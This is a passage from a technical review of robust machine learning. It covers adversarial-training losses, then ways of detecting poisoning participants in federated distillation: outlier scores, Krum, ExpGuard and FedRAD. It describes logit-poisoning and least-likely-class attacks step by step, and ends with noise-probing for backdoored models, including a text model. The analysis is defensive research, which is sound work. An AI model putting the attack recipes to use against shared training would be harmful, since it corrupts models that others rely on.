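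The KL divergence is then 0.40, and the unlikely classes contribute 48% of it, so the objection is correct about the value of the loss. But the gradient with respect to the perturbed prediction's logits is q_j − p_j, which is 0.30 in size for each leading class and about 0.0001 for each unlikely one. Together, the unlikely classes account for only 14% of the total size of the gradient. The search for the perturbation uses the same gradient, so unlikely classes have little influence there.

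The objection is stronger for the original prediction, which TRADES also trains. The gradient for its logits can be written as

p_j [ln(p_j/q_j) − KL(p‖q)]

The logarithm of the ratio remains here, and the unlikely classes account for about 42% of the gradient's total size. The factor p_j keeps each class's effect small, but hundreds of them together can matter.

The experiments do not support the idea that unlikely classes get too much weight. Flattening the weights in the generalized loss, which gives unlikely classes more influence, improved robustness. When Cui and colleagues gave every pair of classes the same weight, robust accuracy was 30.98% and clean accuracy was 67.99%, both higher than with KL divergence. But these tests used only 100 classes.

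If unlikely classes were the main problem, replacing KL divergence with squared error should help more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. In the larger experiments of Pang and colleagues, which used a million generated images, the replacement raised the robust accuracy of a 28-layer network by 0.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.8 on CIFAR-10. But clean accuracy improved more on CIFAR-100, by 2.9 points compared with 2.1.

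The instability on ImageNet therefore remains unexplained. Wu, Goldstein and colleagues avoided it by comparing internal features instead of probabilities. Compared with standard adversarial training, this raised the robust accuracy of a 50-layer network from 37.7% to 39.6% and its clean accuracy from 50.8% to 53.3%. That comparison does not show whether TRADES would have been stable with a different measure of the difference between probability vectors.

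### Gains from data and network size

Changing the loss usually improves robust accuracy by a percentage point or less, while extra data and larger networks have improved it much more. The table compares published results on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with ε = 8/255. The figures come from Pang and colleagues' comparison, except for the last row, which comes from Cui and colleagues.

| Change | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
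|---|---|---|
| KL divergence to squared error, 28 layers | 85.97% → 88.10% | 60.73% → 61.51% |
| KL divergence to squared error, 70 layers | 86.94% → 88.57% | 63.58% → 63.74% |
| 28 layers to 70 wider layers | 85.97% → 86.94% | 60.73% → 63.58% |
| No generated images to 1 million, 70 layers | 85.29% → 86.94% | 57.14% → 63.58% |
| 1 million generated images to 100 million, 70 layers | 86.94% → 88.74% | 63.58% → 66.10% |
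| KL divergence to generalized KL, 20 million generated images | 92.44% → 92.16% | 67.31% → 67.75% |

The data comparisons also involve longer training, so the gains cannot be attributed to the images alone. Even so, adding a million images came with a gain of more than six points, while changing the loss gave less than half a point in each of the 70-layer and 20-million-image settings. Real images also help. When Picot and colleagues added 500,000 of them, their Fisher–Rao model's robust accuracy rose from 51.45% to 59.97%, although the network was smaller. An earlier method reached 59.69% with the same extra images.

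Squared error has a better case on clean accuracy, where it gained about two points with half as many passes through the data as the KL models it was compared with. Lowering β increased clean accuracy but reduced robustness somewhat. With β = 3 instead of 4, the 70-layer network reached 89.01% clean and 63.35% robust accuracy.

A weak search for perturbations can harm robustness far more than a poor loss. Training with one search step instead of ten takes much less computation, but Teymourian and colleagues describe how single-step training can suddenly fail, with robust accuracy under a multi-step attack dropping to nearly zero within a few passes through the data.

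More training data and larger networks help models rank higher on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of accuracy under AutoAttack. In the June 2026 version of their paper, Cui and colleagues claim the best results on it for several settings. On CIFAR-100 without extra images, they report 32.53% against a previous best of 31.85%, though with lower clean accuracy (66.08% against 68.75%). With 50 million generated images, they report 39.37% against 38.83%. On CIFAR-10 with 20 million generated images, they report 67.75%, four points above the best squared-error model from 2022. The claims with generated images are based on comparisons between networks of the same size, so they do not establish that these models rank first among models of all sizes.

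## Scoring participants by their distance from the rest

In federated distillation, the server receives a class-probability vector from each participant for each public input. With twenty participants and 90,000 inputs, that is 1.8 million vectors per round. To judge the participants, the server's operator has to reduce these vectors to one score for each, which involves four choices:

1. **Reference:** what to compare a prediction with, such as the average, a median, a trusted model's prediction or every other participant's prediction.
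2. **Measure:** how to calculate the difference on one input.
3. **Total:** how to combine the differences over all inputs.
4. **Verdict:** a cut-off above which the server excludes a participant, or a weight that shrinks as the score grows.

### The reference

The simplest reference is the average of all participants' predictions, but this includes the attackers' predictions. Suppose, as before, that nine of twenty participants are attackers who send (0, 1, 0), and that the eleven honest ones all send p = (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). The straight-line distance to the average is 0.48 for the honest participants and 0.59 for the attackers. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020), a survey, warns that colluders can shift the centre enough to defeat this kind of check, and notes that a median resists outliers better.

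The geometric median is the vector with the smallest total straight-line distance to all the participants' vectors. In the example it is p, because a small step away from p increases the distance to each of the eleven honest participants by the length of the step and reduces the distance to each of the nine attackers by at most that length, so the total increases. The honest participants are therefore at distance 0 and the attackers at 1.07. The average minimises the total squared distance, which gives distant vectors more influence. The geometric median is less reliable when the honest predictions are spread out, because the attackers' nine identical predictions can then move it.

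A trusted model avoids the need for an honest majority, but the operator needs clean data to train it. *LiBRA* (Tijani, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes one such defence, FLTrust, which trains its own reference model on a small clean dataset in every round. A reference model trained on little data may also be wrong where the participants are right.

The last option is to compare every pair of participants. Krum, a rule designed for model parameters, scores each of n participants by summing its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where f is the largest number of attackers expected. The server keeps the participant with the lowest score. Summing the distances to all other participants would be unsafe, because some attackers could send extreme vectors that make another attacker look central. Krum requires n > 2f + 2, so with twenty participants it allows for at most eight attackers.

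Tijani and colleagues prove when this kind of score works. Suppose any two honest participants are at most Δ apart, and every attacker is at least (1 + γ)Δ from every honest participant:

1. An honest participant has enough honest neighbours to fill its list, so its score is at most (n − f − 2)Δ².
2. An attacker has at most f − 1 colluders, so at least n − 2f − 1 of its listed neighbours are honest. Its score is at least (n − 2f − 1)(1 + γ)²Δ².
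3. The lowest score therefore belongs to an honest participant if (1 + γ)² exceeds (n − f − 2)/(n − 2f − 1).

With two attackers among ten participants, the attackers must be about 10% farther from the honest participants than the honest participants are from each other, and with eight among twenty, they must be 83% farther. The proof uses only the two bounds on distances, so it also works for total variation. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) gives a similar condition for its own all-pairs score, but assumes that the honest vectors lie near a common centre. The paper's proof uses the triangle inequality, so it does not carry over to KL divergence.

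### The measure and the total

The table compares three predictions with the reference p. The first is a variation an honest participant could plausibly produce. The second moves the top class to last place and the others up, and the third gives all the probability to the least likely class. KL divergence takes the participant's vector as its first argument, which keeps it finite.

| Measure | (0.60, 0.25, 0.15) | (0.10, 0.70, 0.20) | (0, 0, 1) |
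|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | 0.12 | 0.79 | 1.16 |
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Square root of Jensen–Shannon | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.006 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| KL(q‖p) | 0.02 | 0.82 | 2.30 |

All the measures rank the three predictions in the same order and clearly separate the honest one from the other two. For crude attacks like these, the choice of measure matters less than the choice of reference.

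The measures differ more once the server adds up their values over many inputs. Taking a square root never changes which of two predictions is farther from the reference on a single input. But it shrinks large values relative to small ones, which can change the order of the totals. Suppose participant A has a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.01 on each of 100 inputs, while participant B has 0.64 on two inputs and 0 on the other 98. The totals are 1.00 for A and 1.28 for B. With square roots, A's total is 100 × 0.1 = 10 and B's is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so A now looks far worse.

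If the divergences over n inputs add up to D, their square roots add up to at most √(nD), and they reach this limit only when the divergences are all equal. An operator who fears a slight bias on every input should therefore add up the square roots, while one who fears rare but severe manipulation should add up the divergences or squared distances. The same applies to straight-line distance and squared error.

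### From scores to verdicts

One common cut-off is the mean score plus a multiple λ of the standard deviation. *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (2023) uses λ = 3 and bounds the chance of flagging an honest participant by exp(−λ²/2)/(λ√(2π)), or about 0.15%. The bound assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution with the estimated mean and standard deviation, but attackers increase both estimates.

If a share α of participants are attackers with the same high score and everyone else has the same low score, the attackers are √((1 − α)/α) standard deviations above the mean. This exceeds 3 only if α is below 10%, so a rule that flags scores more than 3 standard deviations above the mean can catch one such attacker among twenty participants but not two. If nine of the twenty are attackers, their scores are 1.1 standard deviations above the mean.

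A robust z-score avoids most of this problem by replacing the mean with the median m, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the distances |s_i − m|:

z_i = 0.6745 (s_i − m)/MAD

According to the lecture notes *Descriptive Statistics-Based Methods for Outlier Detection in Time Series*, extreme values have little effect on either estimate. The constant puts the result on the scale of ordinary z-scores, because half of all values in a normal distribution lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre.

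Suppose ten participants have average total variation scores of 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13, 0.14, 0.60 and 0.62. The median is 0.115 and the MAD is 0.020. The last two participants have robust z-scores of 16.4 and 17.0, and no other score exceeds 0.9. Their ordinary z-scores are only 1.9 and 2.0, so the three-standard-deviation rule would miss both.

Pérez-Corral, Mestre and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Atypical Clients in Federated Learning via Representation-Level Divergence*, used this score without the constant and computed it from which internal units were active on 128 shared inputs, rather than from class probabilities. When they gave one of ten participants noisy, rotated or blurred images, that participant's score stood out clearly from the others across training rounds. *TinyGuard* (2026) applies the same normalisation to summaries of parameter updates and never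 flags a participant whose score is below the median.

The robust z-score fails if attackers are in the majority. It can also exaggerate trivial differences if most scores are almost equal, because the MAD is then close to zero. Pérez-Corral and colleagues add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but preventing this exaggeration would require a larger floor.

### Two attacks on federated distillation

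Roux and colleagues made the most detailed study of attacks and defences that use only predictions. In their main experiments, nine of twenty participants were Byzantine and training lasted ten rounds. The server trained its model from scratch in each round because early training on poor predictions caused lasting damage.

The theoretical argument uses the earlier result that a share α of Byzantine participants can move the average by at most √2α. The gradient of the server's loss depends linearly on the target vector, so the attack changes the gradient by at most √2αC, where C depends on the server's network and the public inputs. The gradient for the honest targets is therefore also bounded at the point where training on the poisoned targets converges.

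This is a weak guarantee of accuracy. With nine attackers, the limit on the shift is 0.64, which is enough to change many predicted classes. If all the attackers name the same wrong class, that class wins whenever the correct class leads it in the honest average by less than α/(1 − α), which is 0.82 here.

In the first attack, the loss maximization attack (LMA), the Byzantine participants choose the vector that maximises the loss between the honest average and the overall average. Roux and colleagues prove that the best choice is to give probability 1 to the class that the honest participants consider least likely:

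1. The loss is convex in the attackers' vector, so one of the corners of the simplex gives the maximum.
2. Under squared error, naming class i moves the average by a squared distance of α²(1 + Σp_j² − 2p_i). This is largest when p_i is smallest.
3. Under cross-entropy, naming class i adds probability to that class, which reduces the loss by an amount that grows with p_i. The smallest p_i is again the best choice.

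For p, the attackers name class 3, and the overall average becomes (0.385, 0.110, 0.505). The KL divergence from the honest average is 0.38, compared with 0.27 if they name class 2. Attackers maximizing total variation would also name class 3, since naming class i moves the average by α(1 − p_i), which is largest when p_i is smallest.

In the second attack, the class prior attack (CPA), the attackers name the class least similar to the one the honest average favours. Roux and colleagues estimated similarity by calculating how a previously trained model's class probabilities vary together across the public inputs. They note that real attackers would rarely have such a model, so the results indicate how harmful the attack could be. Attackers could use the server's model from an earlier round instead.

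A participant's distance from the consensus does not determine how much harm it does. Both attacks did far more damage than random labels, even though all three move the average by similar distances. Random labels probably do less damage because they have no relation to the images, so the server's network cannot learn a general rule from them. The class prior attack always replaces a given class with the same wrong one, which the network can learn easily.

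### Geometric median, Cronus and ExpGuard

Roux and colleagues tested three alternatives to plain averaging. They ruled out taking the median of each class separately, because the result may not be a class-probability vector. For example, the separate medians of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0, 1) are (0.7, 0.1, 0.1), which sum to 0.9. The geometric median is always a class-probability vector.

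The second alternative comes from *Cronus* (2019), a scheme that lets participants with different model architectures learn from each other's predictions. For each input, the server filters the predictions as follows:

1. Calculate the covariance matrix of the participants' vectors and find its leading eigenvector, the direction in which the predictions vary most.
2. Project every vector onto this direction and discard the 25% that are the worst outliers.
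3. Repeat the calculation on the remaining vectors and discard more until half of the original vectors are left.
4. Average these.

Cronus relies on the idea that colluders who want to move the average without standing out individually must all shift their predictions in the same direction, which increases the variance in that direction. However, it discards half of the predictions even when everyone is honest.

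Both methods treat each input separately, so flagging a participant on one input does not affect how they treat it on the next. Roux and colleagues propose ExpGuard, which combines evidence from all inputs and rounds. In each round, the server calculates an outlier score σ_i for each participant over the whole public dataset and multiplies the participant's weight by exp(−σ_i). It then averages the predictions using these weights. A participant's weight therefore depends on the sum of its scores from all rounds so far.

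Suppose the nine attackers score 1 higher than the eleven honest participants in every round. Their share of the total weight falls from 45% to 23% after one round, 10% after two and 4% after three. Unlike a ranking, the weights depend on the scale of the scores. A difference of 0.001 per input barely affects the weights if the server averages over 90,000 inputs, but if the server adds up the differences instead, the total is 90 and the participant with the higher score loses practically all its influence.

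The score can be a participant's distance from any robust estimate. The most successful version, ExpGuard with filtering, uses the distance along the leading eigenvector, as Cronus does, but doesn't discard any participants. The table gives the server model's final accuracy when nine of the twenty participants are attackers. With no attackers and plain averaging, the accuracy was 80.2% on CINIC-10 and 87.7% on CIFAR-10.

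| Dataset | Attack | Average | Geometric median | Cronus | ExpGuard with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 | Random labels | 76.9% | 79.3% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| CINIC-10 | Least likely class | 54.6% | 75.0% | 71.1% | 77.4% |
| CINIC-10 | Least similar class | 45.9% | 71.2% | 65.9% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random labels | 84.6% | 85.4% | 84.7% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Least likely class | 73.4% | 83.3% | 80.6% | 85.4% |
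| CIFAR-10 | Least similar class | 68.4% | 78.4% | 74.5% | 85.5% |

ExpGuard with filtering recovered most of the lost accuracy under both new attacks. It did less well on CIFAR-100, where its accuracy was 57.2% when attackers named the least likely class, compared with 66.8% without attackers. Each result averages only two runs, and some varied widely. The geometric median's 71.2%, for example, has a standard deviation of 5.2 points. The extra computation was negligible, at most about three seconds per round.

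Roux and colleagues also say that ExpGuard makes every aggregation method more robust, but their figures do not support this. Under the class prior attack on CINIC-10, adding ExpGuard raised the geometric median's accuracy only from 71.2% to 71.9%, and Cronus's from 65.9% to 66.1%. On CIFAR-10, the geometric median's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 10.7%, and Cronus's from 74.5% to 2.3%. The 2.3% is well below the 10% expected from guessing, so the server's model had apparently learned the attackers' labels. This could happen if the attackers had the better scores in an early round, because the mistake carries over into later weights. The CIFAR-10 figures may be unreliable, since the column for plain averaging exactly repeats the CINIC-10 results, probably because of a copying error.

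All participants in these experiments had similar data, and the attackers made no attempt to hide. The next section covers disguised attacks and honest participants with unusual data.

### FedRAD and agreement with the median

Sturluson, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *FedRAD*, score participants without measuring any distance. Participants send their model parameters, and the server runs the models on its own unlabelled images. The method then has four steps:

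1. For each image and class, find the median of the participants' logits and give one point to the participant that supplied it.
2. Divide each participant's points by the total to get its weight.
3. Average the participants' parameters with these weights, also taking account of how much data each participant has.
4. Train the resulting model to reproduce the median logits.

With 10,000 images and ten classes, there are 100,000 points to distribute. Only the order of the logits matters, so an attacker who sends a logit of 900 gains no more influence than one who sends 9. Taking the median of each class separately causes no difficulty because logits do not have to sum to 1.

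Sturluson and colleagues tested FedRAD on MNIST with 30 participants. When ten of them labelled all their training images as zeros and the data were evenly divided, the error rate was 17.3% with plain parameter averaging, 65.2% with distillation from average logits and 8.3% with distillation from median logits. FedRAD's error rate was 5.9%, close to the 5.3% it had without attackers.

The weights mattered most against participants who added strong random noise to their parameters. With ten such participants, median logits alone gave an error rate of 81.0%, while FedRAD gave 5.4%. The noise probably ruined the unweighted parameter average from which the median-only method starts its distillation. Because the server computed the predictions, these attackers could not choose them freely, so the results do not show how well the score would work against Roux and colleagues' attacks.

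### Logit poisoning

Three papers from 2024 examine attackers who alter their predictions directly. *Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that rearranges the values of a prediction. The top class receives the lowest value, and every other class receives the value of the class ranked just above it. This turns p = (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) into (0.10, 0.70, 0.20). The altered vector is still in the simplex and has the same entropy, so a check for unusual confidence would not detect it.

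They tested the attack with 50 participants, 30% of them malicious. In one federated distillation scheme, the attack lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 52.5% to 39.6%. Sending random numbers lowered it to 40.7% and sending zeros to 41.2%, so the rearrangement was only slightly more harmful. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, average accuracy was lower when attackers sent zeros (55.4%) than when they used the rearrangement (58.2%). These averages include the attackers' own models.

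The follow-up paper, *Peak-Controlled Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), separates the victims' accuracy from the attackers'. The new attack gives the second-ranked class a preset value S and every other class −S. A server that expects probabilities can reject such a vector immediately because it contains negative numbers. But if the server averages whatever it receives, the simplex no longer limits the attackers, who can make S as large as they like.

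Yu, Zhu and Hu (2024), in *Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures*, also exploit unbounded logits. They argue that reversing the sign of a logit vector leaves useful information intact. For example, with logits of (0.9, 0.8, −0.9, −0.8), classes 1 and 2 look similar both before and after the reversal. Their attack therefore sorts the classes into likely, less likely and unlikely groups, mixes the values between groups, and moves the largest value to the class that had the smallest. It then multiplies the vector by a factor greater than 1.

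Their countermeasure works as follows:

1. Average each participant's logit vectors over the public inputs of each class.
2. For each class, sort the participants' averages into clusters, and take the centre of the largest cluster as the reference.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between each participant's average and the reference.
4. Turn the similarities into weights with a softmax, and average each participant's weights over the classes.
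5. Use these weights to combine the logits.

Yu and colleagues report that the defence resisted several poisoning attacks on MNIST. But it has two weaknesses. Averaging before comparing can hide an attack on a few inputs, because altering 5% of a class's inputs moves the class average by only 5% of the change. Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, so it detects the shuffling but not the scaling. Similarities lie between −1 and 1, so at a softmax temperature of 1, the largest weight is at most e², or about 7.4, times the smallest. An attacker who multiplies its logits by 10 can more than offset a low weight. A lower temperature or a limit on the vectors' length would help.

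A newer defence, *SVAFD* (2025), lets participants choose whose predictions to learn from and updates these choices during training. In tests of eight attacks on four federated distillation schemes, the success rate of most attacks fell below 20% by the end of training.

### Few direct comparisons of measures

Most of these defences use straight-line distances, projections or cosine similarity. None of the studies compares them with KL divergence, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and total variation on the same predictions and attacks. The reasons for choosing one of these measures over another to score participants are therefore mostly theoretical.

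Some related work uses the other measures for different purposes. *Federated Two Stage Decoupling With Adaptive Personalization Layers* (2023) compares participants' predictions to group similar participants, not to find attackers. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence because KL divergence is not symmetric. *Curse or Redemption?* (2021) reports that KL divergence, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Wasserstein distance all predicted an attack's strength well, but it applied them to the class frequencies in the attackers' training data rather than to predictions.

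*Mitigating Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning-Based Signal Classifiers* (2023) compares distance measures on logits, in an example with two honest and two malicious devices that classify radio signals. The malicious devices were 2.19 apart by the sum of absolute differences, farther than either was from an honest device. Straight-line distance gave the same pattern. But the malicious devices were 0.014 apart under a version of the Wasserstein distance, and at least 0.038 from the honest devices.

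Four devices are too few to establish a general advantage, and this version of the Wasserstein distance has a serious weakness. It matches the entries of two vectors in whatever order brings them closest, without accounting for how far apart the classes are. Applied to single predictions, it would give a distance of zero between p and the rearranged vector (0.10, 0.70, 0.20). The defence also combines distance with accuracy. It uses the average distance to set a minimum accuracy on the server's own labelled data, and excludes devices that fall below it.

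The best-controlled comparison of logits and probabilities comes from Tijani and colleagues. Each participant creates ten artificial inputs per class, adjusted to raise that class's logit in its own model. The participant sends the average logits for each class, or 100 numbers for ten classes, and the server uses them in Krum's score. The researchers calculated several scores on identical updates, with two of ten participants planting a backdoor. Scores based on logits were higher for the malicious participant than for the honest one in 98.8% to 100% of pairs, almost the same as with full parameter vectors. Converting the logits to probabilities with softmax before scoring made the ranking worse in all six settings.

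Softmax saturation may explain this. The artificial inputs push one logit far above the rest, so different models output nearly identical probabilities. Ordinary public inputs would cause less saturation, so the result may not apply to them. The tests also used evenly divided data, and no attacker tried to forge its 100 numbers.

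## Telling attackers from unusual but honest participants

Both attackers and honest participants deviate from the consensus, and some measures place an honest participant farther from it than an attacker. This makes a participant's distance from the rest an unreliable sign of malice.

Suppose the consensus on one input is c = (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). Honest participant A ranks the classes correctly but is overconfident, and sends (0.98, 0.019, 0.001). Attacker B sends (0.40, 0.50, 0.10), which puts class 2 first. The table gives their distances from c in three cases: the vectors as sent, all three vectors softened at temperature τ = 2, and only A's vector softened, at τ = 3. In the formulas, q is the participant's vector.

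| Measure | A | B | A, all at τ = 2 | B, all at τ = 2 | A alone at τ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(c‖q) | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| KL(q‖c) | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.088 | 0.054 | 0.073 | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| Total variation | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Squared error | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

A server that flags the participant with the larger KL divergence will flag the honest one, whichever direction of the divergence it uses. The Jensen–Shannon divergence leads to the same mistake, even though it is bounded. Total variation is slightly larger for B, but the gap of 0.02 is too small for a useful threshold. Only squared error ranks the two correctly by a clear margin.

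Softening every vector at the same temperature makes the problem worse. At τ = 2, A is farther from the consensus than B on all five measures, because softening shrinks B's deviation much more than A's.

Giving A its own temperature works much better. At τ = 3, A becomes (0.73, 0.20, 0.07), which is almost the consensus. Temperature can't bring B as close because it never changes the order of the classes, and the lowest KL(c‖q) B can reach at any temperature is about 0.20. A server could therefore give each participant a single temperature, chosen to bring its predictions as close as possible to the consensus over all inputs. It would also have to average the rescaled vectors, because otherwise an attacker could flatten or sharpen its predictions without raising its score.

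### Calibration and local data

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Chu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Potential of Model Calibration in Federated Learning*, found that federated training on data that differed between participants produced a worse calibrated model on CIFAR-100 than central training did. They think this is probably because each participant's data affect calibration differently.

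Fitting a temperature requires labelled data held back from training, which are often unavailable in federated learning for privacy reasons. The alternative is to penalise the gap between confidence and accuracy during training. Chu and colleagues found that existing penalties helped but still left the model overconfident. Their own method penalises participants most when their models resemble the shared one. This may suit the shared model, but it corrects unusual participants least, and they are the ones a server is most likely to flag.

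Differences in local data are harder to correct. Suppose the three classes are equally common overall, images of each class look the same everywhere, and c is the correct prediction under these conditions. Now take an honest participant whose private data are 14% class 1, 61% class 2 and 25% class 3. By Bayes' rule, the correct prediction for its own data comes from multiplying each probability in c by the frequency of that class and rescaling:

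(0.70 × 0.14, 0.20 × 0.61, 0.10 × 0.25) → (0.40, 0.50, 0.10)

This is the same vector that attacker B sent. The participant is honest and perfectly calibrated on its own data, but no measure can distinguish it from the attacker on this input, because identical vectors have identical distances from everything else. Whether a deviation of this size is evidence of malice depends on how often honest participants have such data, information the server usually lacks.

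### Detection as data become less alike

To simulate participants with different data, researchers usually draw each participant's class frequencies from a Dirichlet distribution. With a concentration parameter of 10, participants have nearly the same mix of classes, while at 0.1 many have only a few classes. According to *SpectralKrum* (2025), when participants' data differ, Krum can switch between groups of honest participants or select an attacker's update that lies between the groups as the consensus. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) reports that honest updates also spread out more, which makes a malicious one easier to hide.

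The measured effect on detection is less consistent. These experiments all concern model parameters or updates, so they are only indirect evidence about predictions:

- **More damage, similar detection:** In *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025), raising the concentration from 0.1 to 5.0 on CIFAR-10 cut the attack's success rate by 16.9 points and improved accuracy by 20.6 points. But the chance that the detector ranked a random attacker above a random honest participant hardly changed.
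- **An effect that depends on the method:** *Poison to Detect* (2025) studies a neighbouring problem, in which participants check for targeted overfitting. For a method that uses flipped labels, the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.84 to 1.0 as the data became more alike. For a method based on fingerprints, it stayed near 0.50 throughout.
- **Better detection with less similar data:** *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) tested nine detectors against three attacks on CIFAR-10. In 23 of the 27 combinations, detection accuracy was higher with the least similar data than with evenly mixed data.

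The last result contradicts the paper's explanation that FLDetector, which predicts each participant's update from its history, performs poorly when participants' data differ. The way the data were split may explain this. The experiment divided 100 participants into ten groups and gave each group extra examples of one class, so every honest participant had several others with similar data. *Decoding FL Defenses* argues that Dirichlet splits are more realistic than such grouping, and finds that they make honest updates more dispersed.

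False alarms can be common even when participants differ only moderately. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* tested the detectors on CIFAR-10 with no attackers. FLDetector flagged 35% of participants per round, FLAME, which clusters the updates, flagged 43%, and DeepSight flagged none. If 5 of 100 participants were attackers and a detector caught all of them but also flagged 35% of the honest ones, only about 13% of the flagged participants would be attackers.

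The paper's own detector, SafeFL-CL, also flagged nobody in this test. It measures the loss of each participant's model on 100 artificial examples, which the server constructs from the history of the shared model. It then trusts the participants whose losses form the largest cluster. The server needs the participants' models for this, so the method doesn't transfer directly to federated distillation.

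*Poison to Detect* suggests comparing participants with others whose data are similar, or adjusting each score for its recent variability. To find others with similar data, participants have to describe their own, for instance by reporting class frequencies, and a dishonest participant could misreport these. If Attacker B claimed frequencies of 14%, 61% and 25%, its prediction would look correct.

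### A limit that no detector can avoid

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, proved that unlike data reduce the share of attackers that any method can tolerate. They consider participants who send gradients, and measure how far the honest gradients are from their average. The mean squared distance may be at most G² plus b² times the squared length of the average gradient. With n participants, f of them Byzantine, no method can guarantee a bounded error unless

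f/n < 1/(2 + b²)

With b = 0, the limit is the familiar one half. With b = 1, it is one third, so a server with twenty participants can tolerate six attackers but not seven. Below the limit, the smallest error that a method can guarantee is proportional to G² f/(n − (2 + b²)f). For six attackers among twenty participants, raising b from 0 to 1 quadruples this error.

The proof constructs two situations in which the server receives the same messages but different participants are honest. A similar argument works for predictions. Suppose the server knows that there are six attackers among twenty participants:

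1. On every input, six participants send u, six send v and eight send the midpoint w. The total variation from w to u and from w to v is Δ.
2. If the participants who sent u are the attackers, the honest average is (6v + 8w)/14. If those who sent v are the attackers, it is (6u + 8w)/14.
3. These averages are 12Δ/14 apart. The server can't tell which situation it is in, so it must choose the same target in both. By the triangle inequality, that target is at least 6Δ/14, or about 0.43Δ, from one of the honest averages.

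If honest participants can differ by 0.30, the server may be wrong by 0.13, no matter which measure it uses or how many inputs it examines. This unavoidable error is tiny when honest participants barely differ.

This is why it matters that the main study of federated distillation assumes participants have similar data. Roux and colleagues acknowledge that malicious contributions become harder to distinguish from unusual but valuable ones as the data become less alike. Their results for ExpGuard, which lowers the weight of participants with high outlier scores round after round, don't show how often it would penalise honest participants with unusual data.

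### Attacks that stay among the honest predictions

Honest participants' predictions vary even when their data is similar, and attackers can hide within this variation. Roux and colleagues tested disguised versions of both their attacks, in which the attackers' predictions on each input stay within the region spanned by the honest ones. This makes the attacks somewhat weaker but harder to detect. The table shows the server model's accuracy when nine of the twenty participants are attackers and the defence is ExpGuard with filtering, the best in the study.

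| Dataset | No attack | Least likely class: open → disguised | Least similar class: open → disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.7% | 85.4% → 83.8% | 85.5% → 83.2% |
| CINIC-10 | 80.2% | 77.4% → 73.3% | 79.2% → 72.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.8% | 57.2% → 49.3% | 62.1% → 46.4% |

The attacks did the most damage on CIFAR-100, possibly because honest participants' predictions varied more, which made attackers harder to detect. Each participant had only about 24 training images per class, compared with about 240 on CIFAR-10.

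Disguising the attacks made them weaker against plain averaging, which doesn't try to detect attackers. Plain averaging was slightly more resilient to disguised attacks than ExpGuard. Roux and colleagues still prefer ExpGuard because the server doesn't know which attack to expect. On CINIC-10, the worst result for ExpGuard with filtering was 72.9%, while an undisguised attack reduced plain averaging to 45.9%.

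Choosing another measure can't solve the problem on a single input. KL divergence in both directions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, total variation and squared error are all convex in the participant's vector. A convex function on the region spanned by the honest predictions reaches its maximum at one of those predictions. For any reference vector, some honest participant is therefore at least as far from it as an attacker in that region, so any threshold that flags the attacker also flags that participant. The same is true of the Hellinger and Fisher–Rao distances, because they rank predictions in the same order as a convex measure.

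Adding up distances over many inputs helps because the most extreme honest participant usually changes from one input to the next, whereas an attacker may be near the edge every time. But ExpGuard already adds up its scores over all inputs and rounds, and it still lost accuracy. One likely reason is that the attackers also move the reference. If nine attackers are all 0.30 from the average of eleven honest participants, the overall average shifts by 0.135 towards them. The attackers are then 0.165 from the overall average, compared with 0.135 for an honest participant at the honest average.

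### Probing models with internal noise

Another approach is to test how a participant's model behaves instead of only comparing its answers. Pan and Tang (2026), in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, do this in decentralized learning, where participants exchange models directly with their neighbours and there is no server. They look for backdoors that a particular trigger in the input activates. Participants with the job of defending the network audit their neighbours as follows:

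1. Run a neighbour's model on a clean input and record its internal features and its prediction.
2. Add random noise to the features, let the rest of the model finish the calculation, and compute the KL divergence from the clean prediction to the noisy one.
3. Repeat this with fresh noise, 8 times for a text model and 16 times for an image model, and average the divergences.
4. Turn the average into a score between 0 and 1 with a decreasing exponential, so that stable models score close to 1.

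With the constant used for text, an average divergence of 0.02 gives a score of 0.90, and one of 0.40 gives 0.14. The reasoning is that an attacker's model needs a sharp decision boundary to give confident answers to triggered inputs but show normal uncertainty on random ones, and noise can push the features across that boundary. An honest model's predictions should change more smoothly. The defender combines this score with two others, one for overconfidence on artificial inputs and one for unusually concentrated internal activity. It converts each to a robust z-score and keeps a running measure of trust in each neighbour.

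Pan and Tang tested networks of twenty participants, including four defenders. The table shows the backdoor's success rate with 30% attackers, with the model's ordinary accuracy in brackets. The text task was to classify sentences from medical abstracts, and the image task was to recognise traffic signs. In a scale-free network, a few participants have many neighbours, while in a regular network, all participants have the same number.

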